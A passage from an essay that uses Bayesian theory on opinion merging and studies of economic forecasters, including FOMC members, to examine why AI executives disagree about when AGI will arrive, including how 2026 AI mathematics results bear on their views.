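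Here, "too opinionated" means giving zero probability to something another person considers possible, which has little to do with how far apart the two people are. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two people at 99% and 1% can satisfy the condition for merging, but two people at one in a million and exactly zero can't, because no Bayes factor can raise a probability of zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary for merging.

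Suppose LeCun gave a probability of exactly zero to language models ever reaching humanlike intelligence, and his opponents ruled out nothing that he thought possible. He could be certain that they would eventually come to share his forecasts, but they couldn't be certain of the reverse, because they think evidence may appear that his zero would prevent him from learning from. He probably doesn't mean zero, but a small enough probability would have much the same effect for many years.

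Nielsen and Stewart also object that the theorem assumes a good deal of agreement at the outset, since the two people must already agree about what is possible. They add that it describes what each person is certain will happen, which doesn't guarantee that it will. The result also requires people to know how to interpret the data. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz show in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* that people who are unsure how to interpret it may never agree.

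Opinions can merge very slowly even under good conditions. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One starts by expecting heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but they are still 23 points apart on some long-run questions, such as whether more than about 64% of tosses will be heads. When the simulation draws a new coin for each run from the more sceptical person's prior, their largest difference on any such question averages 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 points after 2,000.

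Two insiders can therefore make nearly identical predictions about their company's next model and still give quite different dates for AGI. Amodei and Hassabis were in a similar position at Davos, since they largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The evidence about AGI is also much thinner than 600 tosses of the same coin, because there have been only a handful of generations of frontier models, each built with somewhat different methods. *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) shows that if people can start from any priors, including any view of how the evidence bears on the outcome, then almost any finite sequence of opinions is consistent with their all seeing the same data and updating perfectly. The main restriction is that if new evidence could raise someone's estimate, it could also have lowered it. So a long history of disagreement between two insiders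 can't show that they lacked strong shared evidence.

If Gina and Hal mean the same thing by AGI, their disagreement will end at the start of 2031, because by then they will both know whether it has arrived. Private information is useful to the extent that it brings their views closer before then.

### The disagreement as evidence

An outsider who can't see the private information can still use the insiders' disagreement to judge how strong that information is. Suppose the information is either decisive or weak. If it is decisive, insiders would be unlikely to end up far apart, but a few might have started with views as extreme as Hal's, so let the chance of a large gap be 10%. If it is weak, the chance might be only 60%, because people with weak evidence can still agree, for example when they have similar priors.

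A large gap is then six times more probable if the information is weak than if it is decisive. An outsider who started at 50% should now be 86% confident that it is weak. This is the strongest form of the argument from insider disagreement, and it is good evidence. But an outsider who started out 90% sure that the information was decisive would still be 60% sure.

Now allow for definitions and salesmanship. Say there is an even chance that they produce a large gap whatever the insiders have seen. The chance of a gap is then

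0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% = 55% if the information is decisive

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% if it is weak

The ratio drops from 6 to about 1.5, and the outsider who started at 50% should go only to 59%.

| Chance that definitions or salesmanship produce a gap regardless | Bayes factor in favour of "weak" | Outsider who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 86% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 25% | 2.2 | 68% |
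| 50% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 54% |

All these inputs are invented, but the result is much more sensitive to some than to others. Even a 10% chance of an irrelevant cause nearly halves the strength of the evidence. Brockman and Hassabis clearly use different definitions, and everyone in the table of forecasts has a commercial interest, so the lower rows are more realistic for them.

The 10% figure also assumes that the insiders have the same information. Amodei and Hassabis don't, so their companies' results might support different conclusions even if the combined results would be decisive. If that raises the chance of a large gap from 10% to 40%, the Bayes factor is only 1.5. It falls to about 1.1 if there is also an even chance that differing definitions or salesmanship would produce a large gap anyway. The 10% figure suits colleagues at one company better, but the gap inside Anthropic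 seems to have been fairly small.

Collecting more examples of disagreement may not help. Suppose an outsider finds a second pair of insiders who are far apart, and the same definitions and sales motives would affect both pairs. If there is an even chance that these are at work, the Bayes factor for the two gaps together is 0.68/0.505, or about 1.3, lower than for one gap alone. The second gap makes it more likely that definitions or sales motives are responsible, and if they are, neither gap is evidence about the private information. Two disagreements with unrelated causes would have a combined Bayes factor of about 2.1.

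Agreement among insiders would instead be evidence that their private information is decisive. On the original figures, insiders have a 90% chance of agreeing if the information is decisive and a 40% chance if it is weak, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.25 in favour of "decisive". Definitions and salesmanship wouldn't weaken this evidence if they could only increase disagreement. But most AI companies gain from predicting an early date, so their leaders might agree on one whatever their internal results were.

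## How the same evidence can support different forecasts

Gina and Hal disagreed about AGI, but never about what a test result meant. Insiders often disagree about what results mean, and this can lead people who began with the same forecast to different ones.

Suppose Kim, Luis and Mona each give a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. They then learn that an AI model has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Kim thinks this takes general reasoning ability, so she finds the news much more probable if AGI is close. Luis thinks mathematics is a special case because a computer can check a proof, so he finds the news about equally probable whether or not AGI is close. Mona suspects that companies concentrate on checkable problems when they can't make progress on anything else, so she finds the news less probable if AGI is close.

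| | Chance of the news if AGI arrives by 2030 | Chance of the news if it doesn't | Bayes factor | New probability of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| Luis | 50% | 45% | 1.1 | 32% |
| Mona | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 18% |

All three started at the same number, saw the same news and did the arithmetic correctly. Even with much more evidence, they might not learn which of them was right about mathematics.

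### When more data doesn't help

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that people who are slightly unsure how data relate to the truth may still disagree even after seeing unlimited shared data.

Suppose Kim and Luis watch an AI model attempt an endless series of tasks. Kim expects it to succeed at 70% of them if AGI will arrive by 2030 and at 30% if it won't. Luis expects 60% and 40%. If both were certain of their own percentages, they would almost always end up agreeing on whether AGI will arrive by 2030, depending on whether the long-run success rate was above or below 50%. But they would attribute a rate of 65% to luck, however many tasks they had seen, because neither expected that rate in either case. Acemoglu and colleagues consider such certainty unrealistic.

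Now suppose Kim and Luis each allow a one-in-a-million chance that the tasks have nothing to do with AGI, in which case any success rate is equally likely. Over an endless series of tasks, the rate settles at 70%. Kim becomes almost certain that AGI is coming. Luis can't explain 70% by luck, because luck evens out over an endless series, so he decides that the tasks are irrelevant and returns to his starting probability. If Kim initially gave AGI a two-thirds chance and Luis gave it one-third, they end up at least 33 percentage points apart whatever the success rate is. Before they see any data, each is nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other won't.

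Kim and Luis both expect the model to keep succeeding at 70% of such tasks. Their forecasts of the data converge, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they should, but the two still disagree about AGI.

How far apart they end up depends on how improbable Luis considers large surprises. Suppose his beliefs about the true rate follow bell curves centred on 60% and 40%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. A rate of 70% surprises him, but it is about 9 million times more probable on the 60% curve than on the 40% curve, so he ends up agreeing with Kim. If his probabilities instead fall off with the square of the distance, the factor is only (30/10)², or 9. That would raise his probability from one-third to 82%, where it would stay however many more tasks he saw. Narrowing both curves would leave the factor at 9.

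Kim and Luis may also agree closely for a long time before their forecasts diverge. The early data show only whether the success rate is high or low, which both interpret the same way. The difference between 60% and 70%, which they interpret differently, becomes clear later. So two insiders who have interpreted the evidence the same way so far may still disagree as more arrives.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate how such doubts can be sensible with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Similarly, if AI solved three mathematical problems, someone might see a sign of deep insight, but if it solved hundreds in one day, they might conclude that mathematics is easier for machines than anyone thought.

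Kartik and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion, but only for people who agree on what each result would mean. The more informative the test, the closer each person expects it to bring the other to their own view. Gina expected a test that is right 90% of the time to raise Hal's estimate from 5% to only 24% on average. She would expect a test that is right 99% of the time to raise it to 67%, and a perfect test to raise it to her own 80%. Hal would expect those two better tests to lower Gina's estimate to about 10% and 5%, respectively.

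But if Hal thinks the test measures nothing relevant, he will stay at 5% whatever it shows. Gina can't win him over by making it more accurate, and if she knows his opinion of it, she won't expect to. Asking both sides whether a better test would help can therefore help explain why they disagree. If they both expect it to prove them right, they may differ only in their priors. If one side thinks it wouldn't matter, they probably disagree about how to interpret the results.

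### Agreeing on the news but not the verdict

People's opinions can also diverge when they agree completely about what the news means. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) study questions that depend on two unknowns, where people have private information about one and receive public news about the other. If voters learn that a new candidate is fairly good, for example, those who think the incumbent is excellent become surer that they prefer the incumbent, while those who think the incumbent is terrible become surer that they prefer the challenger.

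To test the idea, the experimenters had 48 undergraduates bet on hidden urns. Each urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls, with three balls of one colour for every one of the other in each compartment. The experimenters chose one of four urns at random, and the students bet on whether it came from Group 1 (mostly green and white, or mostly red and black) or Group 2 (mostly green and black, or mostly red and white).

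Each student first saw one private draw from the red-and-green compartment. Alone, this draw gave no information about the group. Everyone then saw the same 14 additional draws, which all came from the black-and-white compartment in half the games and from both compartments in the other half.

Suppose one student has privately seen a red ball and another a green one, and the first public draw is black. Both now think there is a 75% chance that the urn is mostly black. But the student who saw red gives Group 1 a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, while the other gives it 37.5%. If later draws leave no doubt that the urn is mostly black, their probabilities for Group 1 become 75% and 25%. The gap between them grows from 0 before the first public draw to 25 and then 50 percentage points, even though they always agree about the black and white balls.

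The students behaved roughly as predicted. Their disagreement tended to grow when all the public draws came from the black-and-white compartment, but not when the draws came from both compartments, because then everyone was also learning about the red and green balls.

Before making a final bet, the students saw how much everyone had bet on each group so far. They all knew what the four urns contained, so rational students could have inferred enough about each other's private draws to end the disagreement. Students still disagreed in 9 of the 24 games, though only 16 of the 144 final bets went against the majority. On average, students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's, even though the majority had been right in 21 games. Most of this imbalance came from the students, about a fifth of the total, who had favoured one group after the first draw, when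 they had no reason to. They gave their own bets about ten times as much weight as other people's.

Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that people discount information when they have to infer it from others' choices, but not when they see it directly. If that is also true of AI executives, Anthropic would do more to persuade Hassabis by publishing a test result than by announcing a forecast date. However, the participants in the experiment spent an hour betting on coloured balls, so it is limited evidence about how people judge a field they have worked in for decades.

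The theory needs a small change to fit AGI, because most people don't think progress in mathematics makes AGI less likely. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2030 if and only if AI can do research-level mathematics and that ability carries over to work that nobody can check automatically. Kim gives the carry-over an 80% chance and Luis gives it 20%. In August 2026 both see a 50% chance that AI will be able to do the mathematics, so their probabilities for AGI are 40% and 10%. By the end of October both are sure that it can, and their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The gap has doubled from 30 points to 60, though neither has changed their mind about the carry-over.

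### Suspicion about the source

*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that Mona's reaction at the start of this section can be rational. In its model, each public report is the sum of the truth, a constant bias of unknown size and random noise. The noise averages out over many reports, so people eventually learn the sum of the truth and the bias exactly, but they never learn how much of it is bias.

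Suppose AI companies report their models' general ability on a scale from 0 to 100. Luis expects the true figure to be 50 and the reports to be 10 points too high, because companies train for the tests and publish their best results. He is equally unsure about both numbers. The reports then average 80, which is 20 more than he expected, so he attributes half of the difference to ability and half to bias, and concludes that the true ability is 60 and the bias is 20. More reports like these can't change his estimate, because they are just as consistent with a true ability of 80 and no bias.

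In general, the long-run estimate is

new estimate = old estimate + surprise × (V + C) / (V + B + 2C)

where V is the person's variance for the true ability, B is their variance for the bias, and C is the covariance between the two. C is negative for someone who thinks that companies exaggerate most when their models are disappointing. Mona starts from the same estimates as Luis, but her standard deviations are 10 for ability and 20 for bias, with a correlation of −0.8. That makes V = 100, B = 400 and C = −160, so the fraction is −60/180, and the same good reports lower her estimate from 50 to about 43. Suen calls people like her "defiant" learners.

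Even if the reports were perfectly accurate, Luis and Mona would still end up with the wrong answer, because neither could rule out a bias. Their suspicion has some basis, since LeCun said that Meta's team "fudged" its results for Llama 4. People who start out agreeing about a model's ability, and differ only in how much they trust the company, can end up disagreeing about that ability after reading the same reports.

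### The mathematical results of 2026

Insiders at every company could follow the same year of results in mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry (Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, 2026). In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid (Guillen, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, 2026). OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and special cases of another 27% as solved (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of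 the Riemann hypothesis in November.

In August, Schneier on Security still described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". After these results, hardly anyone could defend that claim by the end of October. It is much less clear what the results show about AGI, and how much they matter differs greatly between the views of Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun.

The proofs are strong evidence if one accepts Amodei's view of how AI develops. Kahn reported that in Davos Amodei expected "Nobel-level" scientific research in several fields within two years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the Fields Medal is a rough equivalent, and Leech and colleagues put at least three of the October proofs at that level. By that measure, mathematics got there about nine months after his forecast. In *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths*, the economist Gans (2026) calls mathematicians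 "just the first" and expects nearly every knowledge worker to face the same disruption over the next year or so.

Amodei's forecast depends on whether success at coding and mathematics carries over to the rest of AI research, including deciding which experiments are worth running. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at best indirect evidence that it does.

Hassabis had partly discounted such results in advance when he said in Davos that AI would have to produce breakthrough conjectures of its own. His October interview appeared about two weeks after OpenAI's papers. In it he moved his date for AGI earlier, but he still said that AGI, unlike today's models, would have to think consistently and propose original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026). He hasn't lowered his standard, and it isn't clear whether the proofs had anything to do with the new date.

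For Hassabis, the main questions are whether current methods can produce original ideas and learn continuously, as people do on the job. The proofs are ambiguous evidence about originality. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". He also recognised in both a favourite trick of his that he had used in a recent paper, though he thought the two problems could hardly be further apart. Kim could call this use of the trick creative, since mathematicians often make progress by using an old idea in a new place, while Luis could say that the idea itself came from Sauer.

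It was also too early to judge most of the papers. The day after OpenAI released them, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs so far. In late November, VentureBeat reported that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, which supports Hassabis. But its list of recent work done with AI also includes a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory. If the framework turned out to be right, and its central idea came from the AI, it would be much closer to passing the Einstein test than any proof is. But a computer can't simply check whether a theory of gravity is true, as it can with a proof.

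On LeCun's view, the proofs should carry almost no weight. He argued in Davos that language models succeed because "language is easy", and that systems that can write code and pass the bar exam still haven't given us household robots or fully self-driving cars. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end in July. Mathematics, like language and code, consists of symbols, so a system could be superb at it without being able to predict what happens when someone knocks over a glass. LeCun is asking whether AI needs a model of the physical world, and that can't be settled with a proof. He held the same view in late November, after the October release.

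It is easy to call something irrelevant after it has happened. If LeCun would have said in 2025 that language models would never prove a result like the Riemann hypothesis, such a proof should count against his view. He can reasonably ignore it if he would have said that they might well do so without getting any closer to human intelligence.

### Whether the dispute is technical

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about the future of AI are mainly disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily about the technology itself. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". The two camps differ on three questions:

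- whether intelligence without biology is possible
- how far ahead one can sensibly predict
- what path technology follows over the long run.

Strong opinions on the last question can make the technical details seem unimportant. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought people could be more certain that machines would transform humanity than about how it would happen. Much earlier, the historian Henry Adams had extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to the growth of all technology and thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who says that temperament explains why some people are optimistic about AI and others pessimistic, and that he is "mildly depressed".

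Their argument fits the public debate better than it fits these three insiders. Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun all think that machines can match human intelligence, and they are mostly arguing about the next decade. They also seem to disagree about how to get there. The futurist Ray Kurzweil describes technology as a series of S-curves, in which each method improves quickly and then levels off until a new one takes over. In those terms, Amodei thinks current methods are still on the steep part of their curve, Hassabis thinks they may need one or two additions, and LeCun thinks AI needs a different method.

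That is largely a technical question, and Fisher and Severini accept that debates about whether current methods can keep scaling are often highly technical. Parts of it can also be tested. A company could train two copies of a model, give one much more practice at checkable mathematics, and ask experts to compare their legal advice or experimental designs without knowing which copy produced which. To test continual learning, it could give a model the same job for three months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would. To test LeCun's claim, researchers could try language models and his own systems in the same unfamiliar kitchen.

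AI companies may already have run some of these tests, which would give them private information about how to interpret the public results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, thought the October release could be a real step towards AGI, or it could equally be a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no wider significance. He couldn't tell which, because OpenAI hadn't explained the model's design, its training or how it produced the proofs. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

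OpenAI's researchers know most of what Marcus wanted to know. If Kim and Luis worked there, they might find out that the model had been trained on little except mathematics, or that the same training had also made it much better at law. Either fact could bring their Bayes factors closer together. So insiders at different companies may interpret the same proofs differently because they are relying on different private results about how well such abilities carry over to other fields.

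Tests would work best if each side said beforehand how likely each result would be if its view were right. Otherwise Luis can decide afterwards that the test was irrelevant, as he did with the endless series of tasks.

Even with good tests, part of the forecast would depend on judgment. Hassabis could find out from an experiment that current models can't learn continuously, but not whether someone will solve the problem in one year or ten. To estimate that, he needs a view about how often research produces breakthroughs, which is the kind of belief Fisher and Severini mean.

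## What economic forecasters with the same data disagree about

AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's view of how often research produces breakthroughs against a long record of similar cases. Economic forecasts are much easier to study because dozens of banks, consultancies and research institutes regularly predict US growth and inflation, mostly from the same government statistics, and their predictions can be checked within a couple of years. Economists have used these records to separate disagreement caused by private information from disagreement caused by prior beliefs, though the separation is imperfect.

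### The near and the far future

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, analysed a monthly survey by the firm Consensus Economics, in which an average of 26 private forecasters predicted US growth and inflation for the current and following calendar years. Each year from 1991 to 2008 therefore has 24 rounds of forecasts, starting two years before it ended. The table shows the average spread of the forecasts (their standard deviation, in percentage points).

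| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

As expected, the spread falls in the final year, because by then the government has published much of the data that make up the answer. The large spread at 24 months is more revealing. A forecaster's private information is mostly about the present. A bank, for example, might see its customers spending more this month. But growth tends to return to its long-run average, so news about the present is little help in predicting growth two years from now. Patton and Timmermann estimate that about 89% of any departure from average growth survives from one month to the next, which leaves only 6% after 24 months.

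Suppose Nina and Omar agree that growth averages 2.5% in the long run, but Nina's private data suggest that the economy is growing at 3.5% now and Omar's suggest 1.5%. Priya and Quentin agree that growth is 2.5% now, but she thinks the long-run average is 3% and he thinks it is 2%. If both pairs use the 89% figure, their forecasts differ by these amounts:

| Months ahead | Nina and Omar (different news) | Priya and Quentin (different long-run views) |
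|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Real forecasters disagreed most at 24 months. If private news caused most of their disagreement, they should have nearly agreed at that horizon, like Nina and Omar, so Patton and Timmermann conclude that the main cause is different priors or different models of the economy. They also fitted a statistical model that allowed for both causes. Removing the differences in private news hardly changed how well the model fit the growth forecasts, while removing the differences in long-run views made the fit much worse at all but the shortest horizons.

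Forecasters also tended to stay optimistic or pessimistic from one year to the next. Among forecasts made more than a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third for growth had a 66% chance of staying there the next year, and one in the most pessimistic third had a 58% chance. If the rankings were random, both figures would be 33%. One would expect private news to make different forecasters optimistic in different years. The spread of forecasts didn't shrink over the 18 years, even though the participants could see each other's forecasts from earlier rounds.

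The case is weaker for inflation. The statistical model failed its test because forecasters disagreed more in the last few months than it could explain. It estimated the differences in their private news at 0.49, with a standard error of 14, so the data could hardly have ruled out large differences. Inflation also returns to its average much more slowly. On Patton and Timmermann's figures, about 63% of a departure from the average would remain after two years, so private news about today's inflation could still cause plenty of disagreement in forecasts two years ahead.

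### Information that matters in the long run

In a short blog post, *Disagreement Is Far*, Hanson objects that the result rules out only late-breaking news as the main cause. Forecasters may also have different big-picture information, the kind that leads someone to prefer one model of the economy to another, and in the data this would look just like a difference in models. An AI company's test scores for a model it will release next month are late-breaking news. Three years of failed attempts to make its models learn on the job would be big-picture information, and could affect a forecast of AGI much more.

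Andrade, Crump and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Disagreement*, show that even noisy information about the present can cause disagreement about the distant future. They used a survey of about 50 institutions, with forecasts made between 1986 and 2013 for periods up to 6 to 11 years ahead. The more distant the period, the less the institutions disagreed about growth and the more they disagreed about the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the US central bank steers. Disagreement about inflation stayed roughly level.

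The growth result seems to contradict Patton and Timmermann's, but the surveys differ. Consensus Economics asks about the same year repeatedly, so forecasts made near the end of that year use more data. In the survey Andrade and colleagues used, people forecast near and distant periods at about the same time, with the same information.

Their model explains the disagreement without differences in priors. Forecasters agree about how the economy works, but each gets a slightly different, imperfect reading of current growth and inflation, whose long-run averages drift slowly. When growth comes in high, each forecaster has to guess how much of the increase is permanent, and a permanent increase raises the forecast for ten years ahead as well as for next year. So small differences in what forecasters see now can make them disagree at every forecast horizon. The model also explains why they disagree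 about the federal funds rate. Everyone can look up today's rate, but the future rate depends on future growth and inflation, which they disagree about.

Andrade and colleagues used disagreement about only the next quarter to tune the model, yet the model reproduced the pattern at longer horizons for all three variables. When they held the long-run averages fixed, long-range disagreement almost disappeared. They also note that forecasters with better priors or better information should be consistently more accurate than others, but hardly anyone beats the average forecast for long.

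That is a serious challenge to Patton and Timmermann, whose argument depends on growth returning to a fixed average. But the rival model produces much less variation over time in long-range disagreement than the survey shows. Different priors also easily explain why the same forecasters were on the high side year after year. The rival model may not explain this as well, because it gives no forecaster a lasting reason to be optimistic.

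### From priors to interpretation

Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, estimated how the causes of disagreement change as the end of the forecast year approaches. They assumed that forecasters can differ in their initial beliefs, how much weight they give those beliefs, and how they interpret public news. Differences in initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement 24 months before the end of the year and about 30% one month before it. Over the same period, the share due to interpretation rose from almost nothing to about 70%, while differences in weight hardly mattered.

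The example of Priya and Quentin shows how this might happen. She starts with a forecast of 3% and he starts with 2%. Throughout the year, she thinks public news points to 2.6% and he thinks it points to 2.4%. Early on, the news is vague, so they give it a weight of only 10%. The gap between their forecasts is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.92 points, and 98% of it comes from where they started. Near the end of the year, they give the news a weight of 90%. The gap falls to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28 points, and 64% of it comes from interpretation. Their readings of the news stayed 0.2 points apart, so interpretation explains a larger share only because less of the original gap remains.

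The 70% is a large share of a small disagreement. In Patton and Timmermann's data, the spread between forecasts was only about a sixth as large one month before the end of the year as it was 24 months before.

Lahiri and Sheng's three causes also don't include private information. If some forecasters knew things that others didn't, the method would count the effect as a difference in prior beliefs or interpretation. The estimates help compare prior beliefs with interpretation, but they can't show that either matters more than private information.

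Another reason priors dominate at long range is that forecasters have little evidence to disagree about. In a later study of the G7 countries, *Learning and heterogeneity in GDP and inflation forecasts* (2009), Lahiri and Sheng found that growth forecasts contain little information beyond six quarters. At 24 months, forecasters have learned almost nothing about the year in question. Inflation forecasts were still of some use beyond 24 months, and in some countries beyond 36.

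### Forecasters who can watch each other

*Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turen, 2020) studies a group unusually close to Aumann's conditions. Bloomberg, the financial data company, runs a survey in which forecasters can change their predictions at any time. Anyone who logs on can see each named institution's latest forecast and the average. About 75 forecasters predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014, starting up to 18 months before the end of that year.

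The forecasters still disagreed in the final months of the year, when most of that year's inflation data were already out. They also didn't seem to copy each other. The working-paper version, *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates* (2018), tested a model in which forecasters move towards the average forecast. That model fitted worse than one in which they respond to the monthly inflation figures.

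Part of the explanation is that many forecasters weren't paying attention. In a typical month, only 40–50% of them changed their forecast. Some of the others may have looked at the news and kept their forecast, but as a group they were less accurate than those who updated. Inattention may also affect how to interpret Lahiri and Sheng's result. If Quentin last updated in August and Priya updated yesterday, someone who assumes both have seen the latest figures could mistake his inattention for a different reading of them.

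Forecasters who updated in the same month also disagreed, so inattention wasn't the whole explanation. Giacomini and colleagues conclude that in normal years, inattention and different priors together are enough to explain the disagreement. Forecasters started with different forecasts, trusted them heavily, and adjusted them by Bayes' rule as news came in.

The working paper uses "priors" broadly, however. A forecaster's starting point can reflect a statistical model, temperament, career concerns, an employer's interests or even private information, as long as the effect stays constant over the forecasting period. The study therefore shows that something stable about each forecaster sustains their disagreement, but it doesn't show that this stable factor is a prior in Aumann's sense.

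The explanation failed in the financial crisis. In 2008, forecasts grew further apart as more information came in, according to an American Economic Association article about the study (2020). The researchers think forecasters may have abandoned their old models of the economy and started looking for new ones. If so, a big enough surprise can increase disagreement among people who had been updating their views in much the same way for years.

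### Policymakers with the same confidential forecast

The nearest economic equivalent to colleagues at one AI company is the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its members are the Federal Reserve's governors and the presidents of its regional banks. They all receive a forecast from the Federal Reserve's staff, and they also publish their own forecasts. The public generally can't see the staff forecast for five years, but the members' published forecasts show how much people who share private information still disagree.

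*Forecast Disagreement Among FOMC Members* (Banternghansa and McCracken, 2009) examined 358 individual forecasts from 1992 to 1998 and found that their spread was small compared with that of private forecasts. We would expect this if shared information narrows disagreement, but FOMC members also meet regularly and work for the same institution. Like private forecasters, they disagreed least about the nearest dates. In every year of the data, the spread of inflation forecasts was larger 10 months ahead than 5 months ahead, and larger again at 17 months.

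*Stylized Facts of the FOMC's Longer-Run Forecasts* (2023) found that members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee disagreed widely about where growth, unemployment and interest rates would eventually settle, and that their projections from 2012 to 2022 showed no tendency to converge. It also found no sign that members were using a common framework. Once the date and the committee's chair were accounted for, a member who expected unusually high growth was no more likely than the others to expect unusually high interest rates.

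By 2022, the members' entire range of projections for the long-run interest rate lay outside their 2012 range, and the same was true of unemployment. The members still disagreed with one another, but the committee as a whole had changed its mind. It isn't clear why. Neither actual inflation and unemployment nor the members' forecasts for the current year helped to predict how the long-run projections would move.

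Members also disagree for reasons other than their information or priors about the economy. Each member's forecast assumes that the committee will follow the policy that member considers appropriate. Two members might agree that inflation will be 2% if interest rates rise and 3% if they don't, but the one who wants to raise rates will forecast 2% and the one who wants to leave them alone will forecast 3%. Banternghansa and McCracken also discuss two other economists' suggestion that members use forecasts to win arguments, for example by predicting high inflation because they want tighter policy. *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts* finds that members' forecasts depend partly on their region, career and political affiliation.

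Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* found that the staff's forecast and the members' median forecast were almost equally accurate from 2007 to 2017. The two were also close to each other, although the gap was wider for later years. For growth, it averaged 0.13 percentage points for the current year and 0.28 for three years later. The median can be close to the staff's forecast while individual members are far from it, so this is weak evidence of whether any one member had good judgment.

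The members' middle forecast for inflation was higher than the staff's in 75% of the comparisons and lower in 1%. The members had seen the staff forecast, and after a few years anyone could have guessed that theirs would be higher. By Hanson's theorem, people with a common prior who trust each other shouldn't disagree so predictably. The members' assumptions about policy could explain some of the gap without a difference in priors.

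According to *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018), earlier research found that FOMC members made the staff forecast worse when they tried to improve it. In more recent years they have improved it, and their judgment has added more when the economy was doing badly or its direction was uncertain. One possible reason is that a forecasting model built on ordinary years may miss what is new about an unusual one.

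### What carries over to AI

Economic forecasters learn every year how accurate their forecasts were, on questions they have answered many times before, yet many of them stay consistently above or below the average forecast. People who forecast AGI get no such feedback. Two decades of published statistics didn't make economists agree, so it would be surprising if sharing internal results made AGI forecasters agree.

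These studies are much weaker evidence about how valuable an AI company's secrets are. Private growth forecasters mostly use published government figures, so they have little private information to disagree about. An unreleased model that can prove famous theorems is a far bigger secret than a bank's data on card spending. The Federal Reserve is a better comparison because it has private information. From 1992 to 2001, its forecasts were more accurate than private ones only for inflation, and only over a very short period ahead. That resembles an AI company insider who knows what the next model can do but is much less sure about the one after it.

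But AI also differs from growth and inflation in a way that could make private information more useful at long range. Growth returns to something like an average, so today's news soon stops mattering. AI capabilities keep increasing, and news about how fast they are increasing matters more the further ahead one looks. Kokotajlo recently estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 months, and Lifland estimated every 4.5 months. After six months, the task lengths implied by these rates differ by only about 12%. After three years, one is twice the other, because Kokotajlo's rate gives nine doublings and Lifland's gives eight. If a company had private evidence about which rate was right, it would barely change a forecast for next spring but could greatly change one for 2029. So Patton and Timmermann's reasoning can't show that long-range disagreement about AI comes from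 priors.

AI executives also differ from most economic forecasters in having some control over what they predict, as FOMC members do. Amodei's date for powerful AI presumably assumes something about how much computing power Anthropic will have and whether governments will slow the industry down. If he assumed a slowdown and Hassabis didn't, they could give different dates while agreeing completely about the technology. AI executives rarely state such assumptions, whereas FOMC members say that their forecasts assume the policy each of them prefers.

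Economists also know how close they are to the end of the year, and their disagreement shrinks as the monthly figures come in. Nobody knows how many months are left before AGI. If Lahiri and Sheng's pattern holds for AI, disagreements about what the evidence means should become relatively more important as AGI gets closer. Brockman and Hassabis may already disagree about how to interpret Astra, though they also define AGI differently. Unlike inflation, AGI has no official figure that will eventually show who was right.

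## What panels of AI forecasters show

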